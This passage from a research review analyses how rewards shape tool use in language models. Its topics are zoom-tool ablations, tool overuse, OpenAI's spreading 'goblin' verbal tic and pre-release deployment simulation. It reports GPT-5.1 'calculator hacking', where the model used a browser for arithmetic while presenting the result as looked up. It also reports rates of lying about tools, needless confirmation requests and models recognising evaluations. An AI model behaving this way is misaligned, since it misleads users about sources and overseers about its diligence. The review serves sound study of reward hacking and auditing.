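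To correct this, Ma and colleagues take the questions that the model failed without the tool before training, and measure success after a tool call on that fixed cohort at every checkpoint. Success on the cohort rose substantially. But this measure overstates what the tool adds, because it also counts questions that the model has since learned to answer alone. In the example, the model would now get 230 of the original 400 questions (57.5%) right with the tool available, but it could answer 200 of those 230 without it.

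They therefore also looked at persistent failures, the questions that a model failed without the tool both before training and at the checkpoint being tested. The success rate improved little on either these questions or the full set of current failures. They take this as evidence that better results with the tool did not extend to the hardest questions.

The set of persistent failures also shrinks during training, so measuring on it does not fully remove the problem. In the example, this measurement would show the same misleading fall from 20% to 15%. A stricter comparison would test the starting model's tool use on only the questions still unsolved at the end, which would show the rise from 10% to 15%. The evidence that call gain stopped growing is therefore stronger than the evidence that the models' skill with the tool stopped improving.

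### Lessons that remain without the tool

MED counts every improvement in tool-free accuracy as the model's own. But the model may have learned some of it from using the tool, as in Kim and colleagues' scaffolding explanation. In that case, the contribution ratios understate how much the tool helped during training, though the final gap still measures how much it helps the trained model.

In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for such lessons by training the same starting model on the same data with and without tools, four times each. The score with tools peaked at 0.76 before declining, compared with 0.72 for training without them. The gap between accuracy with and without tools peaked at 6.4 points at step 125 and then shrank to 3.6. Since the overall score was still rising when the gap began to shrink, Cui and colleagues suspect that the model had absorbed part of what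 the tools provided.

They then took the questions that the base model had failed but answered correctly when shown a tool's output, and measured the share that the model trained with tools could answer without them but the model trained without tools could not. These models may shrink a large picture before processing it, which loses some details. The share peaked at about 19% and ended at 14% for questions where the necessary detail survived, but stayed at about 2% where it was lost.

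The difference supports the scaffolding explanation, since training can teach a model to read small print only if the model receives the print. But the 14% probably includes some chance differences between the two training runs. Questions with the detail missing don't control well for these differences, because neither model is likely to answer such questions correctly.

The tool's measured benefit also depends on how the tool-free test is run. When Ma and colleagues left the tool's description in the instructions but forbade calls, Qwen3-VL's accuracy before training dropped from 53.0% to 40.0%. Against that baseline, the tool would seem to add about 21 points instead of 8. The description alone can't explain the drop, since Qwen3-VL's schema gain and harm were each only about one point when it was free to call the tool. They reject this baseline because forbidding calls puts the model in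 an unnatural situation, and recovering from that is not a benefit of the tool.

### Replacing the crops

A positive gap also doesn't show whether the model used what it saw in the crop. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing each requested crop with a crop of the same shape from a random part of the picture. The table gives accuracy on V* for five of their six models. Thyme crops pictures by writing code, and the others call a zoom tool.

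| Model | No tool | Requested crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |

DeepEyes, which was trained to zoom with a bonus for tool use, called the tool in about 80% of its rollouts on V* and gained nothing from it. On HR-Bench 8K it scored 72.0% with the tool and 72.6% without it. In the original DeepEyes experiments, the full model beat one trained without a zoom tool by 11.8 points on the same benchmark. If the finished model does as well without zooming, that lead probably came from what it learned in training and not from enlarging small targets during the test.

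Thyme had a positive gap, but most of it remained when random crops replaced the requested ones. On a fifth benchmark, MME-RealWorld-Lite, its accuracy was 48.9% without the tool, 55.2% with the requested crops and 56.2% with random ones. Someone who tested only by removing the tool would have attributed a 6.3-point benefit to the crops.

The collapse in Mini-o3's and Qwen3-VL's accuracy with random crops overstates how much they depended on correct crops. The models often detected that a crop did not match their request and kept requesting another until they reached the call limit, as Mini-o3 did in 84.8% of its rollouts. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer at the limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but remained well below normal.

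A finer test avoids this problem by changing one crop and keeping everything before it the same. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the probability of the right option and that of the most probable wrong one, before and after each call. For DeepEyes, the gap grew by an average of 0.412 with the requested crop and 0.359 with a random one, so about 87% of the increase did not depend on what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the increases were 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly all of the gain came from the crop's content.

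*Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* reports that models that wrote tool calls during training but never received the enlarged pictures did about as well on average as models that did receive them, with differences of up to about one point on individual benchmarks. The paper suggests that much of the benefit comes from the text of the call, perhaps because the model has to work out what to look for and where.

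On pictures crowded with small details, the content of the crop can matter more. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 23.67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 25.67% with random crops. Both scores were higher than without the tool but lower than with the crops the models selected. Blurring the selected crops also removed much of the tool's benefit.

The stalled gains that Ma and colleagues found may not carry over to other tools, because their findings come from one zoom tool and two related models. Their calculation could still be applied to a search engine or a calculator, since it needs only paired tests and a record of calls. A search engine can supply facts that are in neither the question nor the model, which leaves more room for call gain. Their measure also covers only accuracy, not the resources the calls use.

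## Tool overuse when no bonus is paid

Without a bonus, models in the image experiments often stopped zooming. But models that can run code or search the web often call their tools on questions they could answer without them, even though their reward includes no bonus for doing so. These cases act as a control, showing that a high selection rate can arise without a shaping term. A high rate therefore doesn't prove that a shaping term caused it.

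Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) define tool overuse in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* as calling a tool when the model already knows enough to answer correctly, or when the call brings no new information. Their main experiments use mathematics questions and a Python interpreter, which runs code that the model writes. They also tested models with tools unrelated to the question. The leading models still called one about 20% of the time, and open models did so 37.5% of the time.

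### Calls on easy questions

Sixteen models answered each of the 1,319 school arithmetic problems in GSM8K eight times without a tool. A problem counted as simple for a model if the model got it right at least four times, and as complex otherwise. The models then answered the problems again with the interpreter available but optional.

| Models | Calls per simple question | Calls per complex question | Accuracy change, simple | Accuracy change, complex |
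|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models (6) | 0.53 | 0.58 | −6.8 points | +29.6 points |
| Trained by reinforcement learning to use tools (4) | 1.42 | 1.57 | −3.3 points | +10.8 points |
| General open models (6) | 0.86 | 0.93 | −14.5 points | +1.5 points |

All three groups called the tool almost as often on simple questions as on complex ones. The models trained to use tools made 65% more calls on simple questions than the general open models, but the groups contain different models, so this doesn't show that training caused the difference. Within the trained group, the averages ranged from 0.21 to 3.09.

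The accuracy changes are less reliable than the call counts. Zeng and colleagues used the same eight answers to sort the questions and to measure baseline accuracy. Some questions landed in the simple group because of lucky answers, and some landed in the complex group because of unlucky ones. A fresh set of answers would therefore score lower in the simple group and higher in the complex group, even without a tool.

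The calls themselves can't account for all of the losses either. On simple questions from AIME, a difficult high-school competition, the model GLM-4.6 made 0.07 calls per question, yet its accuracy fell by 15.8 points. Even if every call had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the calls would explain only 7 points of the drop.

Some of the remaining loss may come from merely offering a tool. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 general-knowledge questions that the available tool could not help with. Offering the tool lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the tool in fewer than 8% of trials, yet its accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%. In one case, it correctly identified an anemometer without a tool, but when offered a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Under Ma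 and colleagues' measurements, such losses would count as schema harm because the model never made a call.

### Whether models misjudge what they know

Zeng and colleagues next tested whether models call tools when they need them. They had each model answer every question from GSM8K and two years of AIME 1,024 times without a tool, and used the share of correct answers to estimate how well it could do alone. The model then made eight attempts at each question with the interpreter available.

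Calls did not consistently fall as this share rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions that it got right alone more than 90% of the time, and often made no call on questions that it got right less than 20% of the time. The tool helped it most on questions with a share between 20% and 40%. Above about 80%, the model was less accurate with the tool than without it. (In the earlier test, the same model made only 0.56 calls per simple GSM8K question, a difference that Zeng and colleagues don't explain.)

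They call this pattern a knowledge epistemic illusion, meaning that models underestimate what they know. But the experiment measures tool calls and accuracy, not models' beliefs about their own ability. A model that judged its ability perfectly could behave the same way if it had no reason to save calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) favours a similar explanation, in which models fail to turn their understanding of a task into good decisions about calls. In its tests, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

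Zeng and colleagues corrected the overuse with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one response in a pair over the other. Both responses answered the same question, but the preferred one made few tool calls, typically none or one, and the other made many. Training reduced calls by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B and by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, a model already trained to use Python. Their accuracy on GSM8K rose from 86.1% to 89.6% and from 87.3% to 94.2%, respectively. These results don't establish what caused the overuse, because such pairs teach a model to make fewer calls regardless of how it estimates its own knowledge.

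### Training on final answers alone

In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues tracked how often models called Python during reinforcement learning. They first used worked examples to teach Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters to use Python, then trained them with a reward for the final answer only. Each response could contain up to 16 calls. On AIME questions, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 calls per response to 6.8, and calls increased fastest in the smallest model.

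To judge how many calls would be reasonable, they introduced a measure called tool@1024, computed on the model after it was trained on worked examples but before reinforcement learning. For each question, the measure takes the largest number of calls in any correct response, so a question whose correct responses contain one, two and five calls counts as five. It then averages these maximums over the questions. After reinforcement learning, the models consistently exceeded this limit.

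The limit is generous, since the longest correct response may itself contain wasted calls. But it may be too strict for problems that the earlier model never solves, because there are no correct responses from which to estimate how many calls they need. A trained model might exceed tool@1024 because it now makes progress on harder problems.

A second remedy provides better evidence that tool calls were wasted. Zeng and colleagues continued training the models that had been trained on final answers alone, but subtracted 0.05 per tool call from the reward for a correct answer. The table gives accuracy, with calls per question in brackets.

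| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, before training | 60.7% (1.5) | 10.4% (1.4) | 2.9% (1.5) |
| 7 billion, final answer only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7 billion, with a cost per call | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32 billion, before training | 91.4% (1.0) | 23.3% (1.4) | 15.0% (1.4) |
| 32 billion, final answer only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
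| 32 billion, with a cost per call | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

On AIME 2025, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 2.9% to 23.3% while its tool calls rose from 1.5 to 8.6. About six of those 8.6 calls were unnecessary, since the version with a penalty for each call scored 24.2% with 2.5 calls. Without that comparison, a reader would probably credit the extra calls for the gain in accuracy.

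Across the three benchmarks, the penalty cut the smaller model's tool calls by about two thirds and the larger model's by about 60%. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the smaller model and rose by 0.6 for the larger. The largest drop was from 40.0% to 35.8% on AIME 2024, or 10 attempts out of 240. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the versions with a penalty had additional training.

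Rewarding only final answers doesn't always increase tool calls. On GSM8K, the larger model's calls fell from 1.0 to 0.5, perhaps because it could already solve most questions without tools.

### Why a free call is worth making

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, the model's accuracy is p₀ without the tool and p₁ with it, and a call costs c. The call raises the expected reward when

p₁ − p₀ > c.

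If c is zero, any gain in accuracy makes a tool worth calling. A tool that raises accuracy from 95% to 95.01% is worth calling every time, even though it takes 10,000 calls to gain one correct answer. If c is 0.05, the tool has to raise accuracy by more than 5 percentage points.

A tool bonus can make a call worthwhile even when the call lowers accuracy. Without a bonus, the reward never favours a call that lowers accuracy on average. This may be why training without a bonus had opposite effects on different tools. Su and colleagues' model was less accurate when it used its image tools, so training made those calls rarer. *ToolVision* (2026) also reports that rewarding only the outcome suppresses the use of visual tools. Python can help with competition mathematics, so training made Python calls more common.

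The argument doesn't directly explain tool calls on questions that a model already gets right every time, since those questions provide no training signal without a bonus. The habit of calling the tool more likely spreads from harder questions. For example, a tool might add 10 points of accuracy on a fifth of the questions and subtract 1 point on the rest. Calling it on every question raises average accuracy by 1.2 points, so a policy that can't distinguish the two kinds of question scores higher by always calling the tool than by never calling it.

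A model can also call a tool because of a superficial feature of the question. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 factual questions suited to web search and 500 mathematics problems suited to Python, rewarding only correct answers. In one run, they put a label resembling a web-index entry on every factual question. When tested on school arithmetic, the model searched the web on 40.1% of questions with the label and 0.9% of the same questions without it. Accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so the extra searches were hard to detect from the answers alone.

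Models trained without such a label searched on fewer than 4% of the mathematics problems. This reward therefore allows useless calls without penalty but does not make them inevitable.

The waste can be larger on long tasks. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a benchmark that can require many searches and other tool calls, and judged that 68.0% of the calls could be deleted or merged without breaking the evidence for the answer. That share probably overstates how many calls a better policy could avoid, since an agent can't know in advance which searches will find nothing. But the model reprocesses the result of each call on every later turn, and a reward for correctness doesn't penalize that extra computation.

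### Rewarding completion or precision

A reward can measure progress through a task without penalizing extra tool calls. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments*, generated practice tasks in which each question breaks down into smaller ones that a tool can answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with four different rewards. The table applies their formulas to three invented attempts at a task with four smaller questions, where q is the number of smaller questions solved and p is the number of tool calls.

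| Attempt | Completion: q | Precision: q/p | Product: q²/p | Balanced: 2q/(p + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four solved in 4 calls | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| All four solved in 12 calls | 4 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.62 |
| One solved in 1 call | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rewarding completion alone led the model to overuse tools, because an extra call might solve another part of the task and could never lower the score. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) makes the same point about rewarding a model for matching the steps of a reference solution, since more calls give the model more chances to match a step.

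When precision was the only reward, models left tasks unfinished. A model that has solved one part in one call has the maximum score of 1. If its next call has a 70% chance of success, making that call lowers its expected score to 0.85, so it scores higher on average by stopping.

Multiplying the two quantities made training unstable, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the uneven spread of possible rewards. The balanced formula gave the best overall results, but it doesn't always favour finishing the task. In the example, solving all four parts scores higher than solving one part in one call only if it takes fewer than seven calls.

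### A calculator that raised accuracy

In *Learning to Use Tools* (Xu and Wang, 2026), more tool calls accompanied higher accuracy, and a comparison without the tool suggests that it helped. In the task, Countdown, a model must combine three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 99, 11, 46 and 48 can make 44 as (99 − 11) / (48 − 46). Models often make calculation errors on such problems, so a calculator has an obvious use.

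Xu and Wang taught one model from worked examples to use a calculator and another to work without one, then trained both by reinforcement learning on final answers. Calculator calls rose from below one per rollout to about one, well under the limit of ten. After 100 training steps, the model with the calculator solved 56.6% of 1,024 new problems, compared with 50.6% for the model without it. Another 100 steps with the calculator raised accuracy to 60.7%.

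The 6-point lead may overstate the calculator's value. Training took 9.2 hours with the calculator and 5.7 without it. The worked examples also differed, because those with the calculator included corrected reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the model with the calculator already led by 35.8% to 26.4%, so its lead shrank from 9.4 points to 6.0 during the first 100 steps.

Some calls also only checked answers the model had already worked out. In Xu and Wang's printed solution to the example above, the model works out that 88 / 2 = 44 before it calls the calculator. They don't report the trained model's performance with the calculator switched off, which would show how much it depends on the calls.

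### Telling the three causes apart

A model may call a tool often because a bonus rewards the calls, because nothing penalizes them, or because the tool helps. *Learning When to Use Tools* (Srinivasan) compared three rewards in one synthetic environment. A reward for the outcome alone led to overuse, a naive shaping term led to reward hacking, and a penalty for each call led the agent to use tools selectively. Changing the reward or removing the tool can help identify the cause.

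| Change | Paid habit | Unpriced cost | Useful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the bonus | Calls fall and accuracy holds | No bonus to remove | Calls continue if the model can already use the tool well |
| Add a cost per call | Calls continue until the cost outweighs the bonus | Calls fall and accuracy holds | Calls continue where the gain exceeds the cost |
| Remove the tool from the trained model | Accuracy changes little | Accuracy changes little | Accuracy falls |

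Adding a penalty for tool calls is the most informative of these changes when there was never a bonus. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the penalty removed most of the calls and left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that the model overused the tool because calls weren't penalized. The remaining calls may still have been useful, so a model can benefit from a tool and still overuse it.

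As with zooming, removing the tool from a model that depends on it can give misleading results. Xu and Wang avoid this problem by training a separate model without the calculator, but their comparison also includes whatever the model trained with the calculator learned from using it during training.

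## Creature words and browser calculations in the GPT-5 models

Retraining without a bonus, or testing a model without its tool, helps only when someone already suspects the bonus or the tool. In two cases involving its GPT-5 models, OpenAI first had to notice an odd habit in ordinary conversations. Both habits appeared with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The model mentioned goblins more and more often in its metaphors, and it used a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. OpenAI traced the goblin metaphors to a particular reward, and it later used the browser habit to test a way of finding such behaviour before release.

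### A word that became more common

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with complaints from users that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, which led OpenAI to check the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

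After a 175% rise, the word "goblin" was 2.75 times as common as before, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. If one response in 10,000 had contained the word, the new rate would still be below three in 10,000. The selection rate was therefore probably far below the 100% that Kim and colleagues' image model reached with a tool bonus. Training had favoured the word heavily only relative to its earlier use. No evaluation score fell sharply, and OpenAI didn't find the increase especially alarming at the time.

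In March 2026, OpenAI and its users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. This time the company found that the mentions clustered in the Nerdy personality, a ChatGPT setting that changes the style of responses. Its instructions were to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension with playful language. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of "goblin".

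Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so they had about 27 times (66.7 / 2.5) as many mentions per response as the overall average. All other responses had about a third (33.3 / 97.5) of the overall average. A Nerdy response therefore had, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as a response in another style.

OpenAI reasoned that if "goblin" were a general fashion on the internet, the word would have appeared more evenly. But the clustering alone doesn't show that a reward caused it. Instructions to be playful would produce some mentions of goblins without any special training, and people who choose a nerdy style may ask about fantasy games more often. OpenAI suspected training because the word seemed to become more common with each new model.

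### Comparing answers to the same task

To test this suspicion, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to examine responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Within each task, Codex compared the rewards for responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for responses containing neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score responses with either word higher.

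Responses have to be compared within the same task because some tasks tend to produce both creature words and high scores. Suppose ten responses to a request for a fairy tale all score 0.8, and ten responses to a tax question all score 0.4. Eight of the fairy tales and two of the tax answers mention a goblin. Responses with a goblin then average 0.72 and responses without one average 0.48, although mentioning a goblin has no effect on the reward. Comparing responses within each task gives the correct difference, which is zero.

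The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the difference was. A dataset where creature words added 0.001 to the reward counts as much as one where they added 0.2. Even a tiny difference can matter if the training method divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, as in the earlier calculations. OpenAI doesn't describe its training method.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets either. The smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with higher scores for the words in 16 of them. If each dataset were equally likely to favour or disfavour the words, a result of 16 or more out of 21 would occur about 1.3% of the time. That would be fairly strong evidence that the reward favoured the words if OpenAI had singled out that reward in advance. The evidence is weaker for a reward that stood out in a search, because the more signals a team examines, the more likely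 one is to look unusual by chance. But the same personality also produced most of the goblins in ChatGPT, which makes a coincidence much less plausible.

Two answers to the same task also differ in more than one word. Responses with a goblin are probably more playful overall, and a reward for playfulness would favour them even if the word "goblin" had no effect on the score. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the response again would separate the effect of the word from the effect of the style. OpenAI reports no such test. The distinction may not matter much for the spread of the habit, though, because reinforcement learning makes every word of a high-scoring response more likely, including words that did not raise the score.

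### No measure of benefit to users

The audit measured reward uplift, but OpenAI's account contains no measure of benefit, which here means a change in how well the answers served users. In the mathematics and image experiments, researchers could check whether accuracy improved. A conversational style can't be marked correct or incorrect, so OpenAI would have needed to ask users which of two answers they preferred when only the style differed.

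The creature words may have benefited some users. OpenAI acknowledges that a single "little goblin" could be charming, and that people disagree about whether the habit is delightful or annoying. Users who selected the Nerdy personality may have wanted this kind of joke, but a person seeking help with a spreadsheet had not asked for it.

A reader may enjoy the first goblin but tire of the tenth. Scoring responses one at a time can't capture that change, and neither could a preference test on single answers. The evidence supports the claim that a reward favoured creature words and that training made them more common. It is plausible that these words were useless to users, particularly outside the Nerdy personality, but OpenAI didn't test this.

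### Spread beyond the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the personality reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet a third of the goblin mentions in ChatGPT came from responses without them. To find out whether the habit was transferring, the company tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

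A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. A language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding k to the score of a rare word multiplies its probability by about eᵏ, whatever its starting probability. Suppose training under the Nerdy instructions adds 1.4 to the score for "goblin", and the change carries over fully to other conversations because the same network handles both. The word then becomes about four times as common in each setting, rising for example from 1 in 100 to about 4 in 100 under the Nerdy instructions and from 1 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10,000 elsewhere.

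OpenAI doesn't propose this or any other detailed mechanism, and concludes only that the evidence suggests transfer from the personality training. Another reward that favoured the words in every setting could also have produced parallel increases. Training a second model without the personality reward would help distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report having done so.

The habit could also spread through reused training data. Developers often use responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. If the reward favours playful responses and some of those use the word "goblin", some of the examples will too. A model trained on them uses the word more often, and its own responses may later become examples.

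Suppose 1% of all responses mention a goblin, but 2% of the responses developers keep as training examples do. A model trained to imitate those examples starts the next round at about 2%, and if the selection works the same way again, the following model starts at about 4%. By then, removing the original reward would not remove the habit, because the model would still learn it from the examples.

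OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The examples could therefore have passed on the habit, but the search doesn't establish how much of the increase they caused.

### The corrections and GPT-5.5

OpenAI made four changes, which acted at different points between training and use.

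| Change | What it affected | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 | The conversations with the most creature words | The habit in other conversations |
| Removed the reward signal that favoured creature words | Later training | Models that had already learned the habit |
| Filtered examples with creature words out of the training data | Later training | Any tic that OpenAI had not identified |
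| Added an instruction to Codex | GPT-5.5's responses in Codex | The habit in GPT-5.5 itself |

The first change, retiring the Nerdy personality, reduced mentions of goblins without changing the model. If every Nerdy user had switched to another style and seen goblins mentioned at that style's usual rate, mentions would have fallen by about 66%. OpenAI reports a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, and attributes it to the personality's retirement.

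The changes to the reward and the data came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, but it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had rewarded the habit only under the Nerdy personality's instructions, yet it persisted in a product without them.

OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which prohibits mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want to keep the goblins.

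The corrections to training may have worked, but OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained entirely after them. The data filter also depends on someone spotting the right words. If the personality reward had favoured a less noticeable phrase, users and employees might not have complained about it.

### Calculator hacking

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call the second habit calculator hacking in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper that OpenAI published in June 2026. The model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. For example, it might use the browser only to multiply two numbers, then present the result as something it had looked up.

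Even when the arithmetic is correct, the answer can mislead because the user believes a source supports it. Counting browser calls would also make the model look more diligent than it was. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report issued with that model, tracks the behaviour as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" and lists it among the deceptive behaviours present in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

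Williams and colleagues describe calculator hacking as a form of reward hacking. Their paper covers how OpenAI could have detected the behaviour before release, not how training produced it.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, called deployment simulation, starts with real conversations between users and an existing model. Williams and colleagues choose user messages at random and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model then writes the next response. An automated audit searches these responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate grading model labels known kinds. After release, the team applies the same grading model to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates of misbehaviour with those in the simulation.

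The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying information removed. It covered only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It left out business accounts, Codex and conversations with attached files, so the rates apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic.

The audit can find a behaviour even if the original conversations don't contain it. GPT-5, the model before GPT-5.1, might have answered a question with an ordinary search. If GPT-5.1 receives the same question and uses the browser to do a sum, its new response contains the evidence. An auditor who wrote test questions by hand would probably have had to think of calculator hacking first.

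Realistic conversations also make a test harder to recognise, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests as evaluations.

In a retrospective test, Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but OpenAI already knew about the behaviour when the test was run. Calculator hacking was also relatively easy to find. It had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The researchers regard this one success as limited evidence that the audit would catch other new behaviours.

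Outside researchers could also have found calculator hacking. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' conversations with much older models in 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often in the replays as in real use. But calculator hacking is one of six behaviours, mostly related to tools and longer tasks, for which WildChat forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours, so the close match for GPT-5.1 was better than the method usually achieves in this group.

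OpenAI estimates that its experiments could not measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a replay of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average, and about 37% of such replays would contain none.

### A forecast that was 21 times too low

Williams and colleagues tried to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur in GPT-5.4. They revised the forecasts after the model's release, when they had made the simulation more realistic, but finalized them before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The table gives four of the results, in cases per 100,000 responses.

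| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common. It also predicted that calculator hacking would fall to less than a sixth of GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate more than tripled. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for any of the 20 behaviours. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

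Chance can't explain an error of this size. In 200,000 replayed responses, about the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, the forecast rate would produce roughly three cases and the observed rate about 70. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product.

They reached this conclusion by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any difference in the rates had to come from the simulation or from sampling noise. They compared these replays with the replays of GPT-5.2's conversations to isolate the other source of error, a change in what users ask. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. By that estimate, the imperfect simulation accounts for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking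 forecast's error.

The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated responses through a different software pipeline from the one that serves users, and they have since corrected this. Tools are harder to simulate than plain conversation because their results depend on web pages and files that change. Calculator hacking misuses a tool, so even a slight difference in how the simulated browser responds could make the behaviour more or less common.

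The failure also weakens the claim about detection. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, the replay would have contained about three cases in 200,000 responses. In their audit of real conversations, Williams and colleagues assumed they could reliably detect a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample. An audit of the replay could easily have missed three cases of a behaviour nobody was looking for.

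The typical forecast was much better. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the models it studied. But across all 20 behaviours, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. They did better on the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer than the no-change assumption on eight of them.

Before the real rates were available, OpenAI wrote in the system card that its early simulation results suggested GPT-5.4 was unlikely to increase misbehaviour very significantly. Calculator hacking remained rare, at about one response in 2,800, but its threefold increase is the kind of change the simulation should have predicted.

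### Tracking in later models

OpenAI continued to replay conversations for later models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports some rates of deceptive behaviour that were higher than in GPT-5.4 and others that were lower, and warns that the estimates probably contain meaningful bias. OpenAI later changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after release, so it lost a chance to check whether the simulation had become more accurate.

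For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI still checked for calculator hacking. It replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, and found no cases. This is encouraging, but the GPT-5.4 forecast understated the real rate by a factor of 21. If a replay of 200,000 responses contains no cases, the simulated rate is probably below 1.5 per 100,000. With the same error as before, the real rate could still be about 31 per 100,000, close to the rate for GPT-5.4. Changes to the simulation make such a large error less likely. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error for misaligned behaviours was a factor of 1.5, though the error for any one behaviour could be larger.

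Creature words are not among the 20 behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked, nor do they appear in the GPT-5.6 card's discussion of simulated ChatGPT conversations. The audits test for misalignment, and a goblin metaphor is not obviously misaligned. But the method could also detect verbal habits, since OpenAI notes that it can measure any property of a model's responses. Replaying the same conversations with an old and a new model and counting the words in each set of responses would reveal a sudden increase in a word's use, if the word was common enough to appear in the sample.

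## What the cases share and how to test a suspect term

Counting creature words or browser calculations measures how often a model does something, but not whether doing it helps anyone. The table compares the main cases on both points. Python calls are included as a control because no shaping term rewarded them.

| Rewarded option | Selection rate | Effect on the true objective | How people noticed | Strength of the evidence |
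|---|---|---|---|---|
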